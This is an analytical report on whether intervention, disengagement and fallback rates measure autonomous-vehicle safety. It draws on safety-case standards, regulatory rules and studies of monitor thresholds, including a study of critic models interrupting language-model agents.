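The staffing figures limit how much help the cars can get. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each assistant deals with one car at a time, 70 assistants can give each car at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. That rules out constant supervision, but it still allows almost three 30-second sessions an hour, or about one every five miles at an average of 15 miles per hour. The actual rate is presumably much lower, since assistants will not be busy all the time, but the staffing figures don't show how much lower.

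Tesla told Markey that its remote staff, in Austin and Palo Alto, may as a last resort drive the car at up to ten miles per hour, for instance to move it out of a "compromising position". If the car was stuck in a traffic lane, California would count such a rescue as an immobilization, but not one achieved by advice alone. TechDaily reports that Tesla left the question about frequency out of its reply. Futurism quotes Karen Steakley, who wrote the company's letter, as saying that disclosing such information "would necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets". Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, gave a different explanation, that the numbers would show how limited the systems are.

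In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that the numbers change constantly, follow no common standard and "could be misleading". This is a fair objection to ranking companies by the numbers, but a weaker reason for withholding them from a regulator that could ask each company how it counts.

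Motional, another robotaxi developer, volunteered that about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6% did by 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. Without the total number of sessions, we can't tell from this share whether the cars need less help. If sessions rose from 100 to 1,500 while the cars drove the same distance, 90 would concern obstacles in both years.

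Remote help can also introduce errors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its system can reject advice, but it did not reject this advice. The session would not have counted as a disengagement or an immobilization. Markey's office has announced legislation that includes reporting requirements for remote assistance.

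### What fixed definitions and audits would cure

Supporters of intervention rates can reply that most of these problems lie in how interventions are recorded. Pete Kelly, of the research firm LMC Automotive, told Claims Journal that the trouble "comes down to standardization", and wanted policymakers to spell out when a safety driver should take control. Templeton suggested a classification that separates dangerous acts that would have led to contact from those that would only have broken a traffic rule. It also separates both from excessive caution, routine breaks and a driver's mistaken worry. He thought regulators would still need audits to make sure everyone measured the same way.

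Such a scheme would fix many of these problems. A fixed definition would stop companies from narrowing the count, and auditors with access to the logs could find takeovers that a company had left out. A rule covering every public mile, in testing and in service, would add the missing miles, at least within one state. Aurora already records each remote session, and May Mobility's vehicle logs include every proposal its remote assistants make. An auditor could count the sessions that changed a vehicle's plan and add them to the takeovers.

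Differences between roads would be harder to correct for. Regulators could require a separate rate for each type of road, but the counts would become too small to give a precise rate. Zoox had only 20 disengagements in 2025. If they fell evenly across five types of road, each would have four, and the true rate for each type could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the measured rate to two and a half times it.

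Nor could auditors settle what would have happened without a takeover. They could only check that the company had run its simulation properly.

Safety drivers would also still be under pressure not to take over, and that pressure might grow because a standard, audited rate would matter more to investors and regulators. Auditors could look for late takeovers in the recordings, but they would also have to search the miles without takeovers, because some drivers may have held back when they should have taken over and still not crashed. Templeton has suggested making a crash caused by an automated car cost two or three times as much as one caused by a negligent human driver. Companies would then have no reason to discourage takeovers, but regulators would again have to wait for crashes to judge safety.

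## The case for conditional use: rates as checks on a safety case's assumptions

A fleet's logs can show that an assumption in its safety case is wrong. For instance, a robotaxi company might assume that one trip in a thousand will end in an emergency stop. If the logs show one in a hundred, the company has to redo every calculation that used the figure. It can discover the error before anyone crashes. People who hold the middle view want intervention rates mainly for this purpose. They compare the rate with the value a particular claim depends on, and don't take a low rate as a sign that the vehicle is safe overall.

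### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for automated vehicles' safety cases, calls a metric used in this way a safety performance indicator (SPI). An SPI has an acceptance threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped to write the standard, explains in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) that an SPI should be "directly traced to parts of the safety case" and provide evidence for it. He contrasts SPIs with key performance indicators, such as fuel economy, which help managers to follow a product's progress but may have little to do with safety. A count of takeovers is a key performance indicator when it appears on a chart for investors, and becomes an SPI once the developer states which claim it bears on and at what value that claim fails.

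Some SPIs count collisions, injuries, near misses or traffic violations for the whole vehicle. Others count how often hazards and component faults occur, how often the perception software encounters something unexpected, and how often the vehicle uses a fallback. Koopman also wants to measure how often the fallbacks work.

His example of a component fault shows why a developer should count events that do no harm. A car has two computers so that one can take over if the other fails. The developer has assumed that each fails once a year, but one is failing every ten minutes. Passengers notice nothing, because the second computer takes over each time. The actual failure rate is about 50,000 times the assumed one, so if failures are independent, both computers will be down together about 50,000 times as often as the developer calculated. By counting takeovers, the developer can find the problem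 long before both computers fail together.

Engineers can also use disengagements in an SPI, but only after sorting them. Koopman would count the ones that exposed a surprise, meaning something missing from the system's requirements or from the description of its operating conditions. Takeovers caused by ordinary software bugs would lead to repairs but not be counted. If surprises still occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur as often after launch. A low count is informative only if people are looking for surprises, which includes investigating odd behaviour that did no harm.

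### From a claim to a response

The invented taxi company from earlier has 100 vehicles, each driving 100 miles a day. Its safety case claimed that the fallback takes the vehicle out of danger. Suppose the company makes this claim precise by promising at most one unsafe stop per million miles. It assumes that a taxi will attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) once every 10,000 miles, and that 99% of attempts will end in a safe place. If the other 1% end in an unsafe place, that is one unsafe stop per million miles.

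Each assumption needs its own SPI. The fleet drives 300,000 miles in a 30-day month, so the company expects about 30 MRMs. It counts 40 or more in a month as a breach of the first SPI, which will happen by chance in about one month in twenty if the assumption is right. Two or more failed MRMs in a month breach the second SPI. With 30 attempts and a true success rate of 99%, the chance of a breach is about 4%. At a success rate of 90%, which would mean ten times as many unsafe stops, it is about 82%.

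In the first month the taxis attempt 48 MRMs and all of them end safely, but the company has still breached its first SPI. The taxis now average 1.6 attempts per 10,000 miles, so if 1% of attempts fail, the company should expect 1.6 unsafe stops per million miles. The 48 successes don't show that the fallback is more than 99% reliable, because they are compatible with a success rate as low as 94%.

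The safety case should specify in advance what happens next. Here, engineers review the 48 recordings and find that 20 come from one street, where a new glass building is interfering with a sensor. The company stops serving that street the same day. It then either repairs and retests the software or rewrites the claim with a higher limit and justifies that limit. If it raised the limit to 50 without justification, the SPI would be useless as a check on the claim.

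There should also be a lower limit. If the company expects 30 MRMs and logs only 12, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Before treating the lower rate as evidence of safety, the company ought to check whether the roads have become easier or the monitor has stopped noticing hazards. Neither SPI detects a taxi that needed an MRM and never attempted one. For missed detections, Koopman suggests using three kinds of sensor and having the car follow their majority vote. Engineers then count how often one sensor disagrees with the other two. This shows whether each sensor is as reliable as the developer assumed, but it won't find objects that all three miss.

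### From tolerable harm to a permitted rate

The promise of one unsafe stop per million miles was arbitrary. A real developer has to start from the harm it considers tolerable and work back to the events it can count. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour without the driver having to watch the road. They warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic.

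In an example from Werling and colleagues, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries and 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The automated system's rates must be lower than these by a safety factor that the developer chooses. In the system's figures, they leave out collisions that other road users caused and the system could not have prevented. The comparison favours the system unless the human figures leave out the same kind of collision.

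The engineers next divide the permitted harm among hazards, some of which account for only a tiny share. For example, a tree might fall between the car and the one ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and one such accident in ten would cause a severe injury. The resulting rate of severe injury, 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is 0.4% of the human rate, so they accept the risk without a countermeasure.

A partly blocked lane is more demanding. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, which happens once in every 50 hours of driving. If the automated car failed to react it would always collide, and one collision in ten would be fatal. The death rate from this hazard is therefore

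deaths per hour = encounters per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(death)

If the engineers allow this hazard 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate, then

10⁻⁹ = 0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Assuming a car meets a partly blocked lane every 50 hours, it is allowed to fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. Fleet logs can directly check how often cars meet a partly blocked lane. If they do so every 25 hours instead, the permitted failure probability halves.

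The failure probability allowed by the blocked-lane requirement is too small to measure by driving. Demonstrating it would take an estimated two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter per 50 hours. The proposed solution is to use three separate channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and brake if at least two detect the obstacle. In a related example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively in 1,000 encounters. A cautious estimate puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two fail together at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that combined probability directly would take about 100,000 encounters. To meet the blocked-lane requirement, each sensor would have to miss roughly a fifth as often.

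The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinds two of them together in one encounter in 10,000, the probability of that failure alone is about nine times the calculated probability, and 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of missing it. Koopman's count of disagreements between sensors would help if engineers also look for objects or weather that interfere with more than one sensor.

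An intervention rate may be irrelevant to a safety claim. In BMW's design, an ordinary planner handles most blocked lanes comfortably, and the three channels trigger emergency braking only if the planner responds too little. The engineers do not rely on the planner for safety. If it got worse, emergency braking would become more frequent and passengers would complain, but the blocked-lane claim would still hold as long as the three channels worked and the car encountered blocked lanes no more often.

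### A limit on false braking

ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no component has broken, gives an example in which the counted event is an intervention. An automatic emergency braking system brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and a vehicle behind may hit the car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation.

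False braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions are among human drivers. If human drivers have one such collision every two million kilometres, then by the 3/n bound the test fleet would have to drive six million kilometres without any false braking. If false braking occurs even once, the system fails the test, and the developer cannot just extend the test until the average looks better.

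This limit is stricter than necessary, because most false braking causes no injuries. The standard therefore lets developers divide the permitted collision rate by the probability that a false braking event leads to a collision. If another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those, one in 50 false braking events causes a collision. The limit then becomes one false braking event per 40,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to 120,000 kilometres.

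That fiftyfold reduction comes entirely from two probabilities, and Betschinske and colleagues note that such probabilities can depend on the system, which may influence the situations it gets into. For example, a car that brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic will have someone behind it more than 20% of the time. They add that several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, in which case their rates have to share one limit, and that the calculation gives no confidence level for the individual probabilities. They also question the benchmark, because emergency braking prevents only some rear-end collisions, so a system that caused as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do could do more harm than good. They reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance, found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

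The limit applies only to false alarms, so the developer needs a separate claim, with its own SPI, about hazards the system fails to brake for.

### A safety case built from three factors

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a small safety case for a single hazard, in which a camera-based detector fails to see a stopped car ahead. They ran an existing detector on images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, and recorded which objects it missed. They then trained a monitor to predict misses from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the quality of the image. The monitor uses fuzzy rules, which work by degrees of resemblance to typical examples, and it sorted the images into ten groups. Salvi and colleagues excluded the two groups in which the monitor predicted unreliable detection. For the other eight they calculated

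0.23185 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.00051

The first factor is the rate at which the detector misses a car, the second is the rate at which stopped cars appear, and the third is the probability that a miss leads to a crash. The result is a crash rate per camera frame, which at ten frames a second amounts to about 18 crashes an hour, or one every 2.2 kilometres. Salvi and colleagues intend it as a conservative bound, not a forecast. They leave the acceptance threshold to the user and ask a human expert to judge the result against it.

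The crash probability of 1 is the least realistic factor. By their own account, the vehicle's software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and a crash follows only after five more misses, so a crash takes fourteen misses in a row. If each miss were independent of the last, the crash probability per stopped car would be 0.23185¹⁴, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to one crash in about ten million hours. If a car missed once were always missed again, the probability would be 0.23, which corresponds to 18 crashes an hour. Most of the safety case therefore depends on how misses cluster in time, which separate still images can't show.

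The appearance rate of 0.0022 is also an assumption. It is based on a car that travels at 40 kilometres per hour and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, which might suit a busy city street but not an open motorway. The rate would also halve if the camera recorded twenty frames a second instead of ten, even if the traffic stayed the same. A developer could replace it with a count from its own fleet, preferably per kilometre.

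Only the miss rate comes from data. It allows for sampling error, but Salvi and colleagues used the same groups, learned from the training images, to decide which conditions to exclude and to calculate the rate in the rest, so new images might give a higher figure. Salvi and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that they have covered every relevant kind of miss.

They then tested the monitor itself on new images from the permitted conditions and compared it with four alternatives. The percentages below, calculated from their scores, cover only hazardous misses, which would lead to a collision with the stopped car.

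| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 38% | 39% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses and only about 4% of misses of any kind, yet anyone choosing by intervention rate would have picked it because it intervened least. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety while keeping the detector available, and they suggest that it had little left to catch because they had already excluded the worst conditions. That explanation is partly fair, since only about eleven images contained a hazardous miss. But the results support only their claim about availability, not the one about safety.

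### Waymo's approval criteria

A company deciding whether to release new driving software may find little use for a total intervention rate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before approving a release, and none of them is a rate of interventions or fallbacks. The criteria include system safety, cybersecurity, collision avoidance in test scenarios, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

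Waymo's closest measure to an intervention rate is "impeded progress", which covers improper stops, slowings and strandings, where someone has to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo compares predicted rates with targets for several effects, including delays to other traffic, trips the vehicle cannot finish, and stops near high-speed routes. It also estimates how much such events add to the collision rate. In effect, the company counts some of the consequences of fallbacks instead of the fallbacks themselves, so a taxi that brakes behind a van and drives on ten seconds later might not be counted.

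Takeovers may also affect the predicted collision rate, which combines real collisions with simulations of what would have happened in collisions and near misses during testing and earlier service. A takeover that prevented a crash could add a simulated collision, but one made only out of caution would add nothing. Waymo also consults what it calls "hillclimbing" metrics, which show whether a software change has improved performance. An intervention rate would fit among these metrics as a sign of progress that does not decide approval, although Favarò and colleagues do not mention one.

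The company publishes no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how many strandings would stop a release. It also says no single criterion is enough to establish safety and none outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. Approval can come with limits on mileage, locations and the pace of the rollout, so the company can respond to a worrying result without cancelling the release.

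### What the UK and UN rules require

Britain's safety principles for automated vehicles are not yet binding, and Parliament must still approve them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare the principles, and according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the government has drafted ten. The aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), says officials will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) adds that the principles will inform how the government assesses the fleet's performance over time. The consultation was due to end on 9 September 2026, and the government expects the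 wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

The government has not decided whether that framework will require companies to report interventions. A companion document from the Department for Transport (2026) summarises the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Most respondents who discussed pre-deployment evidence wanted a safety case and test results. For vehicles in service, some wanted companies to report disengagements and MRMs, while several industry respondents argued that leading metrics such as near misses were neither useful nor practical. The government has not adopted these proposals as requirements. Some critics objected to relying on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny.

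The UN rules adopted in June are more definite. Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life, use credible test methods, and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). They must also continuously monitor and report performance once vehicles are in service. A parallel global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests and a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task (GlobalAutoRegs).

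Much of the detail is still undecided. In May, the working group still listed the practical implementation of in-service monitoring as a topic for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. Because the rules rely more on safety cases than on pass/fail tests, a manufacturer that wants to cite its fallback rate will probably have to derive its own acceptance threshold and defend it to an auditor.

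## Whether a lower rate survives a change of trigger threshold

The same software on the same roads has a different intervention rate at each trigger threshold, so the invented taxi company could lower its rate by raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Keeping the threshold at 0.7 holds the standard constant only if the scores keep their meaning, and a software update can shift every score. To find out whether a lower rate reflects better driving, a developer has to compare the old and new versions at many thresholds.

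### How to run a threshold sweep

In a threshold sweep, the developer:

1. chooses a fixed set of encounters, harmless as well as dangerous, and works out which would end badly without an intervention;
2. freezes the planner, the monitor and the fallback;
3. sets the lowest threshold and counts interventions, missed hazards, false alarms and collisions;
4. raises the threshold a little and counts again, until the monitor never intervenes;
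5. repeats all this with the other software version on the same encounters;
6. compares the two versions at equal intervention rates, and again at equal missed-hazard rates.

The better version misses fewer hazards at the same intervention rate and intervenes less often at the same missed-hazard rate. Developers can also match versions on false alarms per minute, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does.

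If the vehicle logged a score for every encounter, replaying the log gives the first three counts, but counting collisions requires a simulator. A log of interventions alone shows which of them would disappear at a higher threshold, but not which new ones a lower threshold would add. California's disengagement reports can't be used for a threshold sweep because they record no score for a safety driver's unease.

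Freezing the software also means freezing settings other than the trigger threshold. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor predicts. In runs without injected faults, predicting two steps ahead instead of one raised the reported fallback figure from 0.17 to 0.67 and cut mission success from 83% to 67%.

Readers also need to check whether a higher threshold makes a monitor intervene more or less often. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (2025) intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe drops below the threshold, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. It raised false alarms on 75% of safe runs at a threshold of 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7.

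### When only the scores have changed

Suppose two versions of the taxi's software go through the same 10,000 encounters, of which 100 are hazards. Both use a threshold of 0.5 on a danger score that has no upper limit in this example. Version A intervenes in 3% of encounters and misses 10% of the hazards. Version B misses 40% of the hazards but intervenes in only 1% of encounters, so it would look three times as good on a chart of intervention rates.

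In fact, B's scores are simply A's divided by two. An encounter that scores 0.8 under A scores 0.4 under B, so B does nothing. If the developer lowers B's threshold to 0.25, B intervenes in exactly the encounters where A does at 0.5. Each row of this table describes both versions:

| A's threshold | B's threshold | Encounters with an intervention | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
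| 0.25 | 0.125 | 800 (8%) | 4 | 704 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 300 (3%) | 10 | 210 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 180 (1.8%) | 22 | 102 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 (1%) | 40 | 40 |

Halving is one example of a strictly increasing function. If B's score is g(s), where s is A's score and g is any such function, then g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t. B with threshold g(t) therefore triggers on the same encounters as A with threshold t. The two monitors have the same curve because the curve depends only on the order in which a monitor ranks the encounters, and both rank them in the same order.

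Developers sometimes rescale scores for good reasons. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. A second model, the critic, predicts whether the agent is about to fail and interrupts it if the predicted probability exceeds 0.6. The critic was overconfident, so they corrected it with temperature scaling, which pulls every probability towards 50% by dividing ln(s/(1−s)), where s is the original score, by a constant T and converting the result back to a probability. For one agent, GLM-4.7, T was 8.81, so a corrected score of 0.6 corresponds to an original score of about 0.97. The correction cut that agent's intervention rate by 71%, although the agent was the same and the critic would still rank any given set of steps in the same order. For another agent, T was 1.05 and the rate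 fell by only 3%.

A real improvement looks different in a threshold sweep. Suppose version C keeps A's monitor but has a better planner, so that only 50 of the 10,000 encounters are hazards. At a threshold of 0.5, it still misses 10% of them, but this is five hazards instead of ten. At 0.75, it misses 11 hazards and intervenes in 1.4% of encounters, whereas A has to intervene in 3% to keep its misses to ten. The share of hazards missed doesn't reflect the planner's improvement, so a developer should also report missed hazards per 10,000 encounters.

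### Choosing the threshold by its misses

A developer can first decide what miss rate to allow, then accept whatever intervention rate results. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that is allowed to miss 10% of unsafe trajectories. The monitor gives a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, a camera image with the planned path drawn on it. It then uses the model's output to estimate the probability that following this path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

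The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning a model's scores into limits on its errors. In its simplest form here, the developer collects n trajectories known to end in a collision, calculates 1 minus the estimated collision probability for each, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The limit is the k-th value, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the permitted miss rate. With 856 unsafe examples and α = 0.1, k is 772. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new trajectory's value is no larger than the 772nd. If new trajectories come from the same mix as the old ones, it will on average miss at most 10% of the unsafe ones. Marques and colleagues also adjust the limit to the scene, giving more weight to past examples that resemble it.

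They tested the monitor in a simulator on 15,321 frames from unseen scenarios. The table gives results for Qwen, one of their two underlying models. The last column is calculated from the other two and the numbers of safe and unsafe frames.

| Monitor | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames with a false alarm | All frames with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% | 1% |
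| Conformal limit, same for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 36% |
| Conformal limit, adjusted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% | 58% |

The model's own classification has by far the lowest alarm rate, but it misses 95% of the dangerous trajectories. The full method comes close to its target but raises a false alarm on half of the safe frames. With the other model, Cosmos, the full method flags 88.4% of unsafe frames and 44.5% of safe ones. A taxi that braked this often would be useless, although the test scenarios were deliberately difficult and there might be fewer alarms on ordinary streets.

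The 10% miss rate may not hold on new streets either. A single limit for every scene was also set to miss no more than 10%, but it missed 22.5%. The method's assumption did not hold because successive frames of one drive resemble each other and the test scenarios differed from those used to set the limit. Adjusting the limit for the scene brought the miss rate back to about 10%.

Adjusting the limit to the scene caught more hazards but raised more false alarms. Without a sweep of thresholds, we can't tell from the table whether the adjusted monitor ranks trajectories better or has only moved further along a similar curve. One comparison with Cosmos is clearer, because the limit that was the same for every scene did better on both measures. It flagged 80.5% of unsafe frames and 30.4% of safe ones, while a cautious reading of the model's own scores flagged 78.1% and 37.3%. Raising the threshold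 on the model's own scores would remove some of those false alarms, but it could not catch more hazards.

### Sweeps that count collisions

Few driving studies repeat the driving at several thresholds and count the collisions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) does this for a program that checks the score of each trajectory proposed by a driving model and looks for an alternative if the score is below the threshold. A higher threshold is therefore stricter. The tests covered 34 simulated routes, and the collision counts below are calculated from the reported averages per route.

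| Threshold | Control steps with a rejected plan | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| 0.43 | 1.1% | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.45 | 1.0% | 5 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 1 | 8 | 76% |
| 0.84 | 8.6% | 0 | 12 | 65% |

Loosening the threshold from its strictest setting to 0.43 lowers the rejection rate from 8.6% to 1.1%, while collisions rise from none to two. Tightening it from 0.01 to 0.40 lowers both the rejection rate and the number of collisions, probably because a very loose check lets the car get into dangerous situations where even a lenient check rejects many of its plans. Replaying a log can't reproduce this drop in rejections, because a stricter threshold can only add rejections in a replay.

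The collision counts are too small to show the shape of the curve. If the two settings were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as two collisions at 0.43 and five at 0.45 nearly half the time. The gap between six and zero is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large about one time in 32 if the collisions were independent.

Some of the rejections may have little to do with danger. Unless the plan fails a basic check, such as one for a predicted collision, its score is

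(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

where each term runs from 0 to 1. A plan to wait safely in lane makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. It passes at 0.45 and fails at 0.60. A strict threshold therefore rejects cautious waiting along with close calls, which may help to explain why so many routes ran out of time.

A threshold sweep can also show that a lower intervention rate came with almost no loss of protection. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) replayed recordings of 41 simulated drives that ended in a frontal collision and 62 without incident. Their emergency brake triggers when avoiding the obstacle ahead would need more than a set deceleration. Raising this threshold from 2 to 4 metres per second squared, with the other settings unchanged, reduced the number of incident-free drives with false braking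 from 23 to 17. The brake still acted at least half a second before impact in 32 of the 41 collisions. The only loss was that it acted at least a full second before impact in 29 collisions instead of 31.

The brake considers only obstacles within a strip along the planned path, and the width of that strip affected the number of collisions caught more than the trigger threshold did. With the trigger at 3 metres per second squared, widening the strip from 1.3 to 1.6 metres on each side raised the number of collisions caught half a second ahead from 32 to 36, and the number of incident-free drives with false braking from 19 to 22.

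In these replays, the recorded car carries on as if it had never braked. When Hiratsuka and colleagues ran their chosen setting in the simulator, scenes with an at-fault collision by the car fell from 35 to 12 of 150 in the first set of runs, but scenes in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25. The competition they had entered did not penalise being hit from behind, so its scoring favoured a setting that might trigger too readily on a real road.

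*Vision Zero* (2019) reports that makers of ordinary emergency braking systems usually tune them for extremely few false alarms and accept more missed hazards in return, because abrupt braking is frightening and risks a collision from behind. A system that brakes more gently could intervene more often, which could prevent more crashes. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) describes a 2019 analysis of American pedestrian crashes in which braking systems that triggered earlier would have prevented a larger share of them. A low intervention rate may therefore reflect only how harsh the fallback is.

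### An accurate monitor that did harm at every threshold

Sometimes intervention lowers the success rate at every threshold tested. Vasudev and colleagues tested a Qwen-3-8B agent on 100 questions that require combining facts from several sources. Without intervention, the agent answered 57% correctly. In the intervention runs, whenever a critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. At thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the success rates were 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48%, respectively.

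The critic judged steps well in separate tests with this agent, scoring a step from a failing attempt higher than one from a successful attempt about 98% of the time. But interruptions also derailed attempts that would have succeeded. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave a 49% success rate, barely worse than the critic's 51% at a threshold of 0.6.

The ranking of the six thresholds means little. In the main experiment, the same 0.6 setting averaged 54.7% over three runs, so chance alone can change a result by as much as most of the differences between thresholds. All six results fell below 57%, which is better evidence, but it comes from one agent and one set of questions.

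Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, with r about 12% and d about 56%. Intervention then helps if more than 82% of tasks would fail anyway, and it did help slightly. In the full test, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 5.8%.

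The percentages don't carry over to driving, because an interrupted agent may abandon a correct answer and start a pointless search, whereas a car that brakes briefly can continue on its route. But the same trade-off applies, and driving has far fewer failures to prevent. If every hazard that version A misses ends in a collision, every intervention in a real hazard prevents one, and one false alarm in 50 causes one, then at a threshold of 0.5 it prevents 90 collisions and causes about four in the original 10,000 encounters. On quiet streets with one hazard per 10,000 encounters, it still causes about four collisions but prevents only 0.9. On those streets, every threshold in the earlier table causes more collisions than it prevents, including 1.0, where the intervention rate is lowest. The break-even point for a threshold of 0.5 is about one hazard in 2,100 encounters. Counting all collisions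 equally understates the monitor's benefit, since a bump from behind usually does less harm than hitting a cyclist, but a developer could weight collisions by severity and repeat the calculation.

### What can go wrong with a sweep

A developer that tries many thresholds and reports only the best one is partly selecting for luck. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their brake on recordings of the same 150 scenes they used to score it, and they warn that the gains may be smaller elsewhere. *AutoAgent0* reports its best results at its default threshold of 0.43, on routes from the same benchmark as its main results, and does not claim that 0.43 is best in general. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold and the success criterion before looking at fresh test data. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of alarms for automated navigation, did this with 2,000 held-out scenarios.

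Even large tests can contain too few of the events that matter. If version A had faced ten hazards and missed one, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Harmless encounters can also be scarce. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency brake on 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead and found only 75 misses. The same trials included only 18 harmless encounters, and the brake triggered in four of them, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%. A sweep of thresholds on those trials would have favoured a very low one, because there were too few harmless encounters to show how many false alarms it would cause.

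The count of missed hazards also depends on its own cut-off. If the developer treats near misses as hazards, it must decide how near is too near. Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, point out that analysts often use a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and that this choice strongly affects how many events count as critical. A developer that lowered the cut-off to one second could report fewer misses without changing the vehicle. Both studies of braking and navigation count only collisions that braking could still have prevented. This is reasonable for judging a monitor, but it leaves out cases where the planner had already made a crash unavoidable, and a safety case has to include those somewhere.

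The curves for two versions may cross. Suppose that when each intervenes in 1% of encounters, version D misses 30 hazards and version A misses 40, but at 3%, D misses 15 and A misses 10. Which is safer depends on how many interventions passengers and other drivers will tolerate, so the developer should state its intended rate before the comparison. Averages can also hide differences in which hazards each monitor catches. Of the 309 preventable collisions in *Dual Stress*, a new alarm based on "stress" in the planner caught 85 that a set of 15 distance-based detectors missed, and the detectors caught 18 that the new alarm missed. Using both would catch more collisions but presumably raise more false alarms, and the study did not tune the combination to raise the same number of alarms as one method alone.

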